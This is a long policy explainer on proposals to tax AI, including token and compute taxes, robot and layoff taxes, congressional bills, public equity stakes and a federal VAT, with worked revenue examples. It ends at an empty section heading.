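Raising the corporate rate brings in nothing from an AI company that has no taxable profit. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. If their customers replace employees with AI in the meantime, the government loses labor taxes before it collects any tax on AI profits. Some lawmakers therefore want to tax the AI itself, or to give the public shares in the companies that make it.

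Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, doesn't recommend one option over the others. But Ramzanali spoke in support of a House bill to tax AI when its sponsors announced it in August.

### What each tax would measure

Ten of Ramzanali's 34 options would tax data centers, and another ten would tax AI companies and their products. Only four would apply to automation itself, and five are general reforms such as a VAT. The table describes the main AI-specific ideas.

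| Instrument | Who pays | What the government measures |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Companies that sell or run AI models | Tokens processed, or their value |
| Tax on computing power | Data center operators and chip buyers | Chips, computing time or electricity |
| Robot tax | Employers | Work that machines do in place of people |
| Layoff tax | Employers | Layoffs, perhaps only those that AI caused |
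| Windfall profits tax | AI companies | Profit above a set return |
| Public stake | Owners of AI companies | Shares in the company |

The government could tax AI tokens by charging a fixed amount per million tokens or a percentage of their price. Rep. Greg Casar of Texas argued in The American Prospect that AI companies already keep the records needed for such a tax, because they often charge business customers by the token. OnLabor, a labor law blog, describes the price of a token as essentially the wage of machine labor.

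A tax on computing power would apply one step earlier, to the chips and data centers that produce the tokens. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) lists an excise tax on data centers' energy among the plans progressives have suggested. Electricity is easy to meter. A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise about $88 million. However, the tax would also fall on non-AI computing in the same building, and it would raise less as chips and models became more efficient, even if AI did more work.

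According to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*, Anthropic envisions a token tax for an economy where people are still the main consumers. It thinks a tax on computing power and hardware might become necessary if AI systems became major consumers of resources.

Xavier Oberson, a tax law professor at the University of Geneva, based his proposal for a robot tax on a Swiss tax on the rental value of homeowners' own homes. An employer would owe tax on roughly the salary a person would have earned for work done by a machine, including software. For the claims analyst on $100,000, the tax would be $15,300 a year at today's payroll tax rate, whether the AI cost $80,000 or $5,000. This is an advantage over the other taxes if companies sell AI at cost.

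Taxing AI directly is difficult because the government would have to decide which systems had replaced people. Spencer Bastani, an economist quoted by Transformer, says it is hard to tell whether a robot replaces labor or just makes existing equipment more productive. A new insurer that used AI from its first day would have no former analysts whose salaries the government could look up. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a law professor at the University of Michigan, expects many companies to put autonomous AI systems into separate corporations to limit their liability. The government could then tax those corporations, but it would still have to work out how much they owed.

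A layoff tax would charge an employer for each dismissal, as the unemployment insurance tax already partly does. A tax only on AI layoffs would need better records of those layoffs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would make large employers disclose them and a bipartisan Senate bill that would improve how the government tracks them. Even with good records, an employer could avoid the tax by not replacing people who quit.

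A windfall profits tax needs a definition of normal profit. Suppose Congress set normal profit at 10 percent of the money invested and taxed anything above that at 50 percent. An AI company that had invested $100 billion and earned $25 billion would owe $7.5 billion. A company with no profit would owe nothing, so this tax has the same timing problem as the corporate tax.

### Casar's bill

Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on August 6 with Reps. Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. The tax would take effect at a low rate even before job losses, and the rate would rise with unemployment.

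PolicyRisk's summary of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* gives the starting rates, which apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent. Companies that develop, modify or sell access to certain large AI models would each year owe the larger of two amounts:

- 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens they process
- 3 percent of what they receive for AI services, including certain deals with affiliated companies

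Casar explained the two calculations in a New York Times interview that appears in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026). If tokens were the only measure, he said, companies could quickly change what counts as a token to reduce their tax.

The 3 percent charge would usually be larger. A company that sold $1 billion of tokens at the market price would owe $20 million by the token calculation and $30 million by the revenue calculation. The token calculation would give the higher figure only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the revenue, for example because the company runs a free chatbot. The bill, which its supporters call a token tax, would therefore work mostly as a 3 percent sales tax on AI, with a minimum charge for AI that companies give away.

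The unemployment measure is U-4, which counts the unemployed plus people who have stopped looking because they believe there is no work for them. It doesn't distinguish AI from other causes, so an ordinary recession would raise the tax too. U-4 would also miss some of the damage to the budget. A displaced lawyer who retires early or takes a job at half the salary isn't counted as unemployed but pays much less tax.

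All the money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. States, cities, tribes, schools, unions and nonprofits could apply for grants to hire people in 17 areas, including child care, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to be full-time, which the bill defines as at least 30 hours a week, and come with health coverage and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could pay for training.

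The 3 percent rate would raise $3 billion for each $100 billion of AI revenue, enough to pay for about 40,000 jobs if each cost $75,000 a year with benefits. In RAND's scenarios, AI displaces about 17 million people. Higher rates during high unemployment would pay for more jobs, but the fund would have to be many times larger to employ even a tenth of those people.

Because the money would go into a trust fund, the tax would also not directly replace lost federal revenue, including the lost payroll tax for Social Security and Medicare that Patel and Mathur describe in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. Those programs would benefit only through the payroll tax on the new workers' wages.

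The House referred the bill to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee. Rep. Ro Khanna became a cosponsor on August 20, and PolicyRisk lists no recorded votes. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A token tax on one company's AI use

Suppose an insurer replaces 100 claims analysts, each paid $100,000, with an AI system that uses 1 trillion tokens a year. At $8 per million tokens, the system costs $8 million a year, or $80,000 per former job, which matches the monopoly price in the earlier example. At 50 cents per million, it costs $500,000 a year, or $5,000 per job, which matches the at-cost price.

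The table compares a 3 percent tax on the bill with a fixed tax of 24 cents per million tokens. The two taxes raise the same amount at the higher price.

| Price per million tokens | Tokens used | Yearly AI bill | 3% tax | Fixed tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | 1 trillion | $8 million | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| $0.50 | 1 trillion | $500,000 | $15,000 | $240,000 |
| $0.50 | 4 trillion | $2 million | $60,000 | $960,000 |
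| $0.50 | 16 trillion | $8 million | $240,000 | $3.84 million |

When the price falls by 94 percent, the insurer has to use 16 times as many tokens for the percentage tax to raise as much as before. Revenue from the fixed tax falls much less, but the tax rises from 3 percent of the price to 48 percent. Congress would have to keep lowering it to avoid discouraging AI use far more than intended.

If the 100 analysts find no other work, the government loses about $2.85 million a year in labor taxes. The 3 percent tax replaces about 8 percent of that at the higher AI price and about half of 1 percent at the lower price. Replacing all of it would require a tax of 36 percent at the higher price and 570 percent at the lower price.

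Like a tax on profits, a percentage tax on AI sales is therefore weakest when companies sell AI at cost and displaced workers find no jobs. In RAND's worst case, the government would lose $490 billion. Replacing that with a 3 percent tax would take more than $16 trillion of AI sales, over half of GDP.

### Collecting tax before AI companies make a profit

Supporters of an AI tax have a better argument when AI is expensive but AI companies aren't yet profitable. In the example, the AI company earns $7.5 million a year more than its system costs to run. If that were taxable profit, the 21 percent corporate tax would raise $1.58 million, more than six times the $240,000 raised by the token tax. But if the company spends the $7.5 million on research and new servers and deducts it all, only the token tax raises any money.

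Casar makes a similar point about timing, arguing that a tax on AI sales would raise more as companies used more AI and more people lost their jobs. Economists often say it is more efficient to let companies earn as much as they can from AI and then tax the profit, but Casar replies that profits may have little to do with AI. Sales tax revenue would rise with AI use only if spending on AI rose too. In one case, the insurer in the example used four times as many tokens and still paid less tax than before.

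Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who backs the bill, argues in Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that the tax would raise little if AI did not replace millions of workers. On that view, Congress could adopt it now without doing much harm if the predictions of job losses were wrong. But AI could also become widely used by helping people do their jobs, without displacing many of them. The tax would then raise a lot of money even though the job losses it was meant to address had not happened.

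Bill Gates supports taxes on tokens and robots because he thinks the present tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines." A 3 percent tax would do little to change that, since in the example it adds only $150 to $2,400 to the yearly cost of replacing a $100,000 analyst.

Other supporters think the public has a claim on AI's earnings whatever happens to jobs. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue that a tax is the best way to secure the public's position as a co-owner of AI. Taxing AI also has some political appeal. Ramzanali cites an October poll in which 64 percent of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

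Congress could also raise money from the industry by ending tax breaks. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. A 3 percent tax on AI sales would raise that much only if sales reached $2.5 trillion. This comparison somewhat overstates what ending the breaks would raise, because some of them only delay taxes the companies owe.

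### Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a broader bill, the Make AI Work for Americans Act, on September 24. His *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a federal trust fund for workers, job seekers and communities. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reports that taxes on digital advertising, AI use and AI companies' "excess profits" would pay for it.

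This mix depends less on AI prices than Casar's tax does. Large technology companies already earn a lot from advertising, and the excess profits tax would raise the most under monopoly pricing. The combined revenue from the three taxes is unclear, and Kelly's office did not immediately respond when Roll Call asked for an estimate.

The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time. It would support small businesses and pay for training in jobs that depend on human judgment, trust or physical presence. Unemployment benefits would rise to at least 75 percent of a worker's previous pay for 26 weeks.

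The benefit increase alone could be expensive. If AI displaced 1.1 million people a year, the pace in the earlier 15-year example, and each had earned $70,000, 26 weeks of benefits would cost about $29 billion a year. Existing unemployment insurance would cover part of that, and many people would find work before the 26 weeks ended. But the higher benefits would also go to people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

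Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes supporters including the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers. The bill had no cosponsors when Roll Call reported on it the day after its introduction.

### Sanders's 50 percent stake

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own part of the AI companies. In June, he proposed what he described as a one-time 50 percent tax on their stock, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*.

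Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company would pay by issuing new shares to a public fund. A company with 1 billion shares would issue another billion. It would spend no cash, but a founder who had owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent.

Osmonbekov names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as the targets, but the bill's definition of an AI company is much wider. It includes any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from operating data centers, making AI chips, developing advanced robots or developing large AI models. Some companies with other businesses would first have to separate their AI operations into a new company, and the tax would apply only to that company.

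The tax would in effect recur, because whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion raised $10 billion from new investors. The matching shares would shift about $5 billion in value from its existing private owners to the fund. This would make it more expensive for AI companies to raise money for new data centers. Founders of younger companies would also expect to give up half their ownership once sales passed $200 million, which could discourage them from starting or expanding an AI business.

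The bill would allow Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, less administrative costs, on direct payments to Americans and on needs such as health care, education and housing. If the AI companies were together worth $1 trillion, the fund would hold $500 billion and could pay out up to $25 billion a year, or about $74 per U.S. resident. Alaska's oil fund paid residents $1,000 each in 2025. For the fund to match that, the companies would have to be worth about $13.6 trillion.

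It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the money would presumably have to come from dividends, which young technology companies often don't pay. The fund could hold very valuable shares for years and still have little money to spend.

A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and choose representatives for the companies' boards. The representatives would promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety, even when those goals conflicted with a company's financial interests. A representative could, for example, oppose a profitable product that would displace many workers. That might protect revenue from labor taxes, but it would reduce the value of the public's shares. Taxes give the government much less say over such decisions.

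A public stake would be worth the most under monopoly pricing and much less if competition pushed AI prices down to cost. Owners would probably challenge the plan in court as an uncompensated taking of their property. Roll Call reported in September that Sanders's bill had no cosponsors.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

OpenAI has called for taxes related to automated labor and for higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income. In a 13-page policy paper, OpenAI argues that these taxes could protect programs such as Social Security without slowing AI adoption, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. The paper doesn't specify rates or explain how the government would collect the taxes.

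OpenAI also proposes a public wealth fund, financed by AI companies and the government, that would pay returns directly to citizens. Sanders cites this proposal in support of a public fund, but contributing an unspecified amount is very different from giving up half the company. If the government's contribution were invested as cash in AI companies, OpenAI could receive money from the fund.

The paper also proposes expanding energy infrastructure faster, which OpenAI needs for its data centers. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, called the paper a "policymercial" because parts of it read like product pitches.

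In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, it would give more Americans investment accounts, which could be partly funded with shares in AI companies. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment insurance and back rules to slow job displacement, as long as they applied to all companies. It also discusses new taxes in case unemployment exceeds historical peaks. These include higher capital gains taxes, consumption taxes and levies on tokens, computing power or AI revenue, but Anthropic isn't yet ready to advocate any of them.

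Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share and, according to PYMNTS, has acknowledged that AI taxes would directly affect its revenue. But its timetable would postpone that cost for a long time. If a tenth of the workforce lost their jobs and kept looking for work, unemployment would be around 15 percent, well below the roughly 25 percent of the Great Depression. RAND's scenarios without new jobs could therefore happen in full without reaching the point at which Anthropic considers new taxes.

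Neither company answered Osmonbekov's questions about whether it supports the taxes or ownership plans now in Congress. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would be willing to pay a 10 percent token tax. The tax would probably cost DuckDuckGo far less than it would cost a company whose main business is selling AI.

### Would taxing AI make the economy less productive?

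The main economic objection to a token tax comes from a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that, under certain conditions, a government that needs revenue should tax what people earn or buy and avoid taxing what businesses use to produce goods. Most businesses buy AI for production, so a token tax goes against this advice.

Suppose an insurer can process a batch of claims with AI for $97 or pay a person $99 to do it. A 3 percent token tax raises the cost of AI to $99.91, so the insurer chooses the person. The same work then uses $2 more in resources, and the government collects no token tax. If the government taxed final income or spending instead, the insurer would choose AI, and the government could tax the gain afterward.

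A tax on sales can also build up along a supply chain. If a software company modifies an AI model and resells it, the original developer and the software company could each owe 3 percent, unless Treasury rules prevented this. Customers might then pay a total tax of about 6 percent.

Casar sees it as an advantage that the tax would slow AI use, because workers would have more time to adjust. The Diamond-Mirrlees result doesn't rule out such a tax, because it assumes that the government has good enough taxes on income and spending to deal with inequality directly. In practice, Congress can't easily set one income tax rate for people whose jobs machines can do and another for everyone else, but a tax on machines can indirectly help the people they displace.

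João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, find that a robot tax makes sense while current routine workers, who can no longer switch occupations, are still working. Once they retire, the best rate is zero, because younger people can choose different careers. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, estimate that the best tax is between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value. They find that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality rises.

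Casar's starting rate of 3 percent is close to these estimates, but they are for industrial robots, not AI services. A bigger problem is that the main reason for the tax in both models is to reduce inequality. Industrial robots have mostly displaced factory workers with modest pay, whereas RAND expects AI to hit highly paid workers hardest. A tax that slowed AI displacement could therefore preserve a lot of income tax revenue, but it would do less to reduce inequality and might even increase it.

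The automation tax of about 10 percent that Acemoglu and his coauthors support is meant instead to offset the low tax rate on equipment and software. This argument applies whether AI displaces clerks or lawyers, but it would be weaker if Congress taxed capital and labor more equally.

### Redefining tokens and moving AI use abroad

AI companies define their own tokens, so a company could halve its bill under a fixed tax per token by doubling the amount of text in each one, without changing the service. Casar's tax avoids this by using the tokens' value and the company's revenue. But many companies sell AI as part of a larger product. If an office software subscription costs $30 a month and includes an AI assistant, someone has to decide how much of the $30 is for AI.

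Kelly's bill uses a different unit. It sets a price on "computational processing" and defines one unit as 10 kilobytes of data, according to a Bloomberg Tax commentary quoted by Leahey (2026). Companies can't redefine a kilobyte, but the amount of data is a poor measure of the work's value. A 5,000-word legal memo is about 30 kilobytes of plain text, or three units, while a short 10-megabyte video clip is 1,000 units. Yet the memo is much more likely to replace an expensive hour of human work.

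AI use can also move abroad. A tax on data centers is the easiest to escape, because customers in Ohio can use servers in Canada. A tax on sales to American customers is harder to avoid, since it can apply wherever the servers are. The insurer with an $8 million AI bill could avoid a 3 percent sales tax by buying through a foreign subsidiary, but it would save only $240,000, which may not be worth the trouble. Companies would have more reason to do this if unemployment pushed the tax rate up.

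Companies can also download open-weight models, whose files are public, and run them on their own computers, which may leave no seller to tax. Casar's bill would tax the company that uses the model, but only if it uses it to reduce workforce costs. The government would have to prove why each company used AI, the same problem that makes a robot tax difficult. An insurer could say that it installed the model to answer customers faster and that its analysts left on their own.

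Even if the government enforced a token tax perfectly at home, some foreign competition would escape it. An American company could stop buying AI for its bookkeeping and pay a firm in another country to do the books with untaxed AI. The government would then lose both the token tax and the labor taxes on the bookkeeper's job.

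## The case for taxing spending instead of wages

An American company that sends its bookkeeping abroad can escape a token tax, but its customers would still pay a tax on what they buy from it. This is one reason some economists would replace lost labor tax revenue with a consumption tax, such as a VAT.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, make the most complete version of this argument. They consider an extreme case in which machines can do nearly all paid work, and expect the economy to reach it in two stages. At first, AI displaces workers but people are still the consumers, so a consumption tax can fund the government. Later, AI systems use a growing share of the economy's output themselves, for example to build data centers and power plants. Households then buy only a small part of that output, and governments may have to tax what the AI systems accumulate.

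Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Korinek and Lockwood say the company had no input into their analysis and no right to review their recommendations. Their advice against taxing computing power for now would suit AI companies, and Anthropic's thinking about token and computing taxes follows the same two stages. But their argument rests mostly on tax theory from the 1970s.

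### Why Korinek and Lockwood prefer a consumption tax

Higher taxes on labor raise more from each hour of work but lead people to work fewer hours, which limits how much a government can collect from them. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the limit as a share of output is s/(1 + εs), where s is the labor share and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the government can collect at most 44 percent of output when the labor share is 57 percent, but less than 10 percent when the labor share is 10 percent.

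US labor taxes raise about 11.5 percent of GDP. By this formula, some tax rate on labor could still raise that much unless the labor share fell below about 12 percent. RAND's scenarios, in which a tenth of workers are displaced, involve a far smaller change. For displacement on that scale, the better arguments for a consumption tax are that more people pay it and that it doesn't discourage saving.

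A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. With a VAT of 25 percent, someone who earns $100 and spends it all gets $80 of goods and pays $20 in tax, the same as under a 20 percent wage tax. Someone who sells $100 of shares and spends the money also pays $20 in VAT, but would pay nothing under a wage tax.

A VAT does not reduce the return on saving as long as its rate stays constant. Under a 25 percent VAT, $125 buys $100 of goods today. Invested at 6 percent, the $125 grows to $132.50 in a year and buys $106 of goods, so the saver still earns 6 percent. A 20 percent tax on the interest would cut that return to 4.8 percent.

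Korinek and Lockwood conclude that a government could replace any tax on the normal return with a higher consumption tax, pay some of the money back to households, and leave nobody worse off. They acknowledge that this holds only if people can borrow freely and their earning power doesn't change over time. A displaced analyst has just lost earning power and may struggle to get a loan, so the result is least reliable for the people AI hurts most. Korinek and Lockwood would also accept some tax on the normal return if evasion or other practical problems kept the consumption tax too low to reduce inequality.

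### How a VAT would apply to AI

Suppose a law firm charges a family $300 for a will and uses $100 of AI to draft it. Under a 10 percent VAT, the AI company adds $10 to the law firm's bill and sends it to the government. The law firm adds $30 to the family's bill, subtracts the $10 it has already paid, and sends in the other $20. The government collects $30 in total, which is 10 percent of the will's $300 price.

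A VAT would also collect $30 if the law firm used a paralegal, a free open-weight model or a Canadian AI service. Countries with a VAT usually tax imports and exempt exports, as the Tax Foundation explains, so foreign suppliers gain no advantage. The tax also doesn't depend on where the AI company records its profits. The government wouldn't have to define a token or find out why the law firm bought AI, so a VAT avoids most of the problems with taxing AI directly.

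Korinek and Lockwood would limit AI-specific taxes in the same way. They accept a token tax on consumer chatbots but not on AI used in manufacturing or research, because taxing what businesses use in production makes the economy less efficient. They would tax a robot's house-cleaning services but not ownership of the robot. They compare taxing computing power to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution.

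Under Korinek and Lockwood's rule, the insurer in the earlier example would owe no tax on its $8 million AI bill. The government would tax the customers' premiums instead, if the VAT covered insurance. Many countries exempt insurance, and exempt companies usually can't reclaim the VAT they pay on purchases. An exempt insurer would therefore pay VAT on AI but not on its analysts' wages, which is the kind of tax on business AI that Korinek and Lockwood want to avoid.

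A new VAT alone would not serve RAND's aim of raising demand for labor. The Tax Foundation points out that a VAT increases the tax burden on labor and reduces hours worked, because wages buy less. It used its model to estimate that a 10 percent VAT would reduce employment by 2.5 million full-time jobs and GDP by 2.6 percent. If Congress used the revenue to cut the payroll tax, workers would get at least some of it back, and people living on profits and savings would pay part of the VAT.

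### When income moves from wages to profits

In a hypothetical economy with $1,000 of income, workers earn $600 in wages and owners earn $400 in profits. Households spend $800 and save $200. A 20 percent wage tax and a 15 percent VAT would each raise $120. AI then displaces a quarter of wages, which fall to $450.

| | Wages | Profits | Spending | 20% wage tax | 15% VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
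| Before AI | $600 | $400 | $800 | $120 | $120 |
| Lost wages become profits, spending unchanged | $450 | $550 | $800 | $90 | $120 |
| Lost wages become profits, owners save most of them | $450 | $550 | $700 | $90 | $105 |
| AI sold at cost, prices fall | $450 | $400 | $650 | $90 | $97.50 |

If spending doesn't change, wage tax revenue falls by $30 and VAT revenue stays the same. If companies paid 15 percent corporate tax on the extra $150 in profits, the government would recover $22.50 of the $30.

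The VAT's advantage is smaller if owners save most of their gains. It nearly disappears if AI companies sell at cost and prices fall, in which case the corporate tax recovers nothing either. A VAT would therefore help in RAND's worst case, but much less than the simplest version of the example suggests.

### How much a federal VAT would raise

CBO's *Options for Reducing the Deficit* (2024) gives official estimates for a 5 percent VAT. A broad version would cover most goods and services, but not existing housing, schooling through high school, or financial services without explicit fees. A narrow version would also exempt groceries, health care, new homes and higher education. The last column below is a rough calculation based on CBO's figures, adjusted for the size of the economy.

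| VAT base | Revenue from a 5% VAT in 2027 | Revenue per percentage point | Rate needed to replace RAND's worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | $350 billion | $70 billion | About 7.5% |
| Narrow | $220 billion | $44 billion | About 12% |

CBO's estimates already subtract the income and payroll tax revenue the government would lose because of the VAT. At the size of the economy in fiscal 2025, each percentage point of the broad VAT would raise about $65 billion, compared with RAND's worst-case loss of about $490 billion. Replacing the same loss with the corporate tax would require a rate of at least 44 percent. Even a 12 percent VAT would be well below the roughly 20 percent that many European countries charge.

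The Tax Foundation expects a VAT to raise about twice as much revenue as CBO does. It estimates that a 10 percent VAT would reduce deficits by $16.3 trillion over ten years, or by $13.0 trillion after allowing for a smaller economy. On those figures, a VAT of 4 or 5 percent would cover RAND's worst case. The estimates differ largely because the Tax Foundation assumes the tax would apply to spending equal to about 72 percent of GDP, far more than CBO's revenue figures imply. Exemptions could therefore affect revenue as much as the rate does.

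Under either estimate, little money would be left for the existing deficit. McBride finds that VAT revenue would hold up better than revenue from taxes on the wealthy, but that a 5 percent VAT would delay the federal debt problem by only a few years.

### Poorer households and rebates

The most common objection to a VAT is that, like excise taxes, it takes a larger share of poorer households' income. A rebate can offset this, but Congress would then need a higher rate to raise the same amount. A yearly payment of $2,000 to each of roughly 130 million households would cost $260 billion, which would add four percentage points to the VAT rate.

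| | Income $40,000, taxable spending $30,000 | Income $400,000, taxable spending $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% VAT, no rebate | $2,250 (5.6% of income) | $11,250 (2.8%) |
| 11.5% VAT, $2,000 rebate | $1,450 (3.6%) | $15,250 (3.8%) |

With the rebate, the two households pay about the same share of their income. A rebate is a better remedy than exempting groceries and the other items in CBO's narrow version. Those exemptions would require a slightly higher tax rate, 12 percent, and would give the largest tax breaks to rich households, because they spend the most on food and health care.

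Korinek and Lockwood also suggest a progressive tax on income minus savings. A couple who earned $400,000 and saved $150,000 would owe tax on $250,000, at rates that rise with spending. Weinzierl (2025) notes in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* that the US income tax already works somewhat like this for most households, because it lets people deduct many kinds of saving.

Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, doubts that a universal basic income would be enough to help societies adjust to mass displacement, and suggests using VAT revenue to subsidize work. A work subsidy fits better than an unconditional rebate with RAND's aim of keeping people employed. Korinek and Lockwood reply that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people don't take into account, such as social connection or political stability.

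### Retirees and owners who save

If Congress introduced a 10 percent VAT, a retiree who had earned $100,000, paid 20 percent of it in tax and saved the remaining $80,000 could buy only about $72,700 of goods with those savings. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that an unexpected VAT increase is in effect a tax on existing wealth. In their theory, this is an advantage because the tax can't discourage people from building up wealth they already have. The tax also applies to fortunes made from AI shares.

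If the VAT raised prices, retirees' income would buy less. Social Security benefits would rise with prices, which would protect part of that income but cost the government some of the new revenue. Congress could also phase in the tax, but that would give people time to buy cars and appliances before it took full effect.

Owners can postpone the tax by not spending. If a founder spends $1.1 million today, a 10 percent VAT raises $100,000. If the founder invests the money at 6 percent and spends it 20 years later, the VAT raises about $321,000, which is worth $100,000 today at the same rate. Heirs would pay when they spent the money, so stepped-up basis would not help them.

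The objection is still serious for the budget. The government needs revenue when workers lose their jobs, and would have to borrow while it waited for the founder to spend. It would collect nothing if the founder used their money to buy other companies or spent it abroad.

### Falling prices

Cheap AI can reduce VAT revenue too. In the earlier example, a 10 percent VAT would raise $30,000 if the tax-preparation firm charged $300 for each of 1,000 returns, but only $1,000 if it charged $10. VAT on customers' other purchases could make up the difference, but not if total spending in dollars fell, as in RAND's deflation scenario. Korinek and Lockwood's model doesn't capture this loss because it measures output in goods, not dollars.

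Lower prices would also make some government purchases cheaper. VAT revenue would shrink in proportion to taxable spending, so if that spending fell by 10 percent, the broad VAT rate needed for RAND's worst case would rise from 7.5 percent to about 8.3 percent. Corporate tax revenue could fall much faster if competition eliminated profits.

### How RAND's excise taxes differ from a VAT

Under the excise taxes that Price and Suresh recommend, companies generally get no credit for the tax on what they buy. A trucking company, for example, pays the diesel tax and may pass it on in its prices, but under a VAT it would get credit for the tax on its fuel.

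Excise taxes also raise much less than a broad VAT would. Congress has not changed the gasoline tax of 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993. According to CBO, adding 15 cents a gallon to the gasoline and diesel taxes and raising them with inflation would bring in about $21 billion in 2027, less than a third of what one percentage point of a broad VAT would raise.

Excise taxes and a VAT could work together. Korinek and Lockwood expect different tax rates on different products to become more useful as AI displaces labor. People without jobs have more time to cook, clean and repair things themselves, and governments can't tax that work. A uniform VAT makes a dishwasher more expensive but doesn't tax washing dishes by hand. Higher rates on goods that people use in time-consuming activities could partly correct for this. Weinzierl is not convinced that the benefits would justify the added complexity.

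### If AI systems keep what they produce

A consumption tax raises little revenue if hardly any output goes to consumers. This could happen even if humans keep control of AI, for example if a few owners already had everything they wanted and reinvested nearly all their profits. Korinek and Lockwood model the extreme case, in which an AI entity owns all the capital and people live on what the government collects from it. If the government takes too much now, there will be less capital to tax later.

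In the simplest version of the model, the best annual tax on the AI's capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If AI systems owned $10 trillion in assets that grew to $12 trillion in a year, the tax would take $480 billion and leave $11.52 trillion to keep growing. With the same 20 percent growth but a different assumption about how people weigh current against future consumption, the best rate is about 11 percent. The model gives a reason to tax accumulated AI capital but is not a reliable guide to the rate.

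The corporate tax could be a starting point, but Korinek and Lockwood say it would have to cover everything the AI accumulates, not just accounting profit. For now, when AI companies spend their income on research and servers instead of reporting it as profit, the government still collects labor taxes from the people who do much of that work.

Weinzierl sees less need for new theory. If people remain in control of AI, governments can use existing capital taxes, and discouraging some investment would matter little in such a rich economy. Weinzierl also asks why AI that people do not control would let them tax it.

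## How much work AI will displace, and whether displaced workers find new jobs

How urgently the government needs new sources of revenue depends on how much work AI displaces and whether displaced workers find other jobs. Under monopoly pricing, RAND's revenue results with new jobs differ from those without them by 2.3 percent of GDP. ITIF sees little danger because it expects most displaced workers to move to other occupations.

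### The source of the 10 to 15 percent estimate

Wenger and his colleagues write that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. They cite this estimate in a footnote without explaining there who made it, what data went into it or what counts as displacing an hour of work, and its source has not been traced.

Estimates of how much work AI will displace depend heavily on what they count. Suppose AI can draft the letters that take up five hours of a claims analyst's 40-hour week, or 12.5 percent. An estimate of the work AI could do includes those five hours even if the insurer never buys the software. An estimate of time saved includes them only if the insurer uses the software, but the analyst may spend them on other claims for the same pay. An estimate of lost work includes them only if the insurer employs seven analysts instead of eight, which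 is the only one of these outcomes that reduces the government's labor tax revenue.

Estimates of what AI could do are often much higher than RAND's figure. McKinsey estimates that AI agents could already perform tasks that make up 44 percent of US work hours, according to California Insider's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours*. Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong of Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 25 percent of work hours but would displace 6 to 7 percent of jobs, Fortune (2026) reported in January.

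The closest match in size comes from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who compared the work of 151 million Americans in 923 occupations with what AI tools can do. They found that AI can already perform tasks worth 11.7 percent of all wages, according to GlobeSt (2025). This measures what AI can do now, not how many jobs will be lost over 15 years. An earlier study, RAND (2023), produced a similar figure of up to 15 percent, but that was the share of workers whose occupations were highly exposed to AI patents by 2019.

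An early estimate of the time AI saves was much smaller. Equitable Growth's *What impact is artificial intelligence having on the U.S. labor market* cites research that put it at 1.4 percent of work hours, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week.

Wenger and his colleagues present their figure as a risk to revenue, which makes sense only if it counts paid hours that people lose. In that case, it is roughly twice Goldman's forecast of job losses. If it counts tasks that AI could do, it is low, and much of it might never lead to job losses.

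Either way, the pace is modest, at most 1 percent of work hours a year. The Carnegie Endowment distinguishes "alarmed" experts, who expect AI to replace much of white-collar labor within about a decade, from "patient" ones, who expect gradual change. RAND's estimate is closer to the patient view.

### How AI progress becomes job loss in the Anthropic Institute's model

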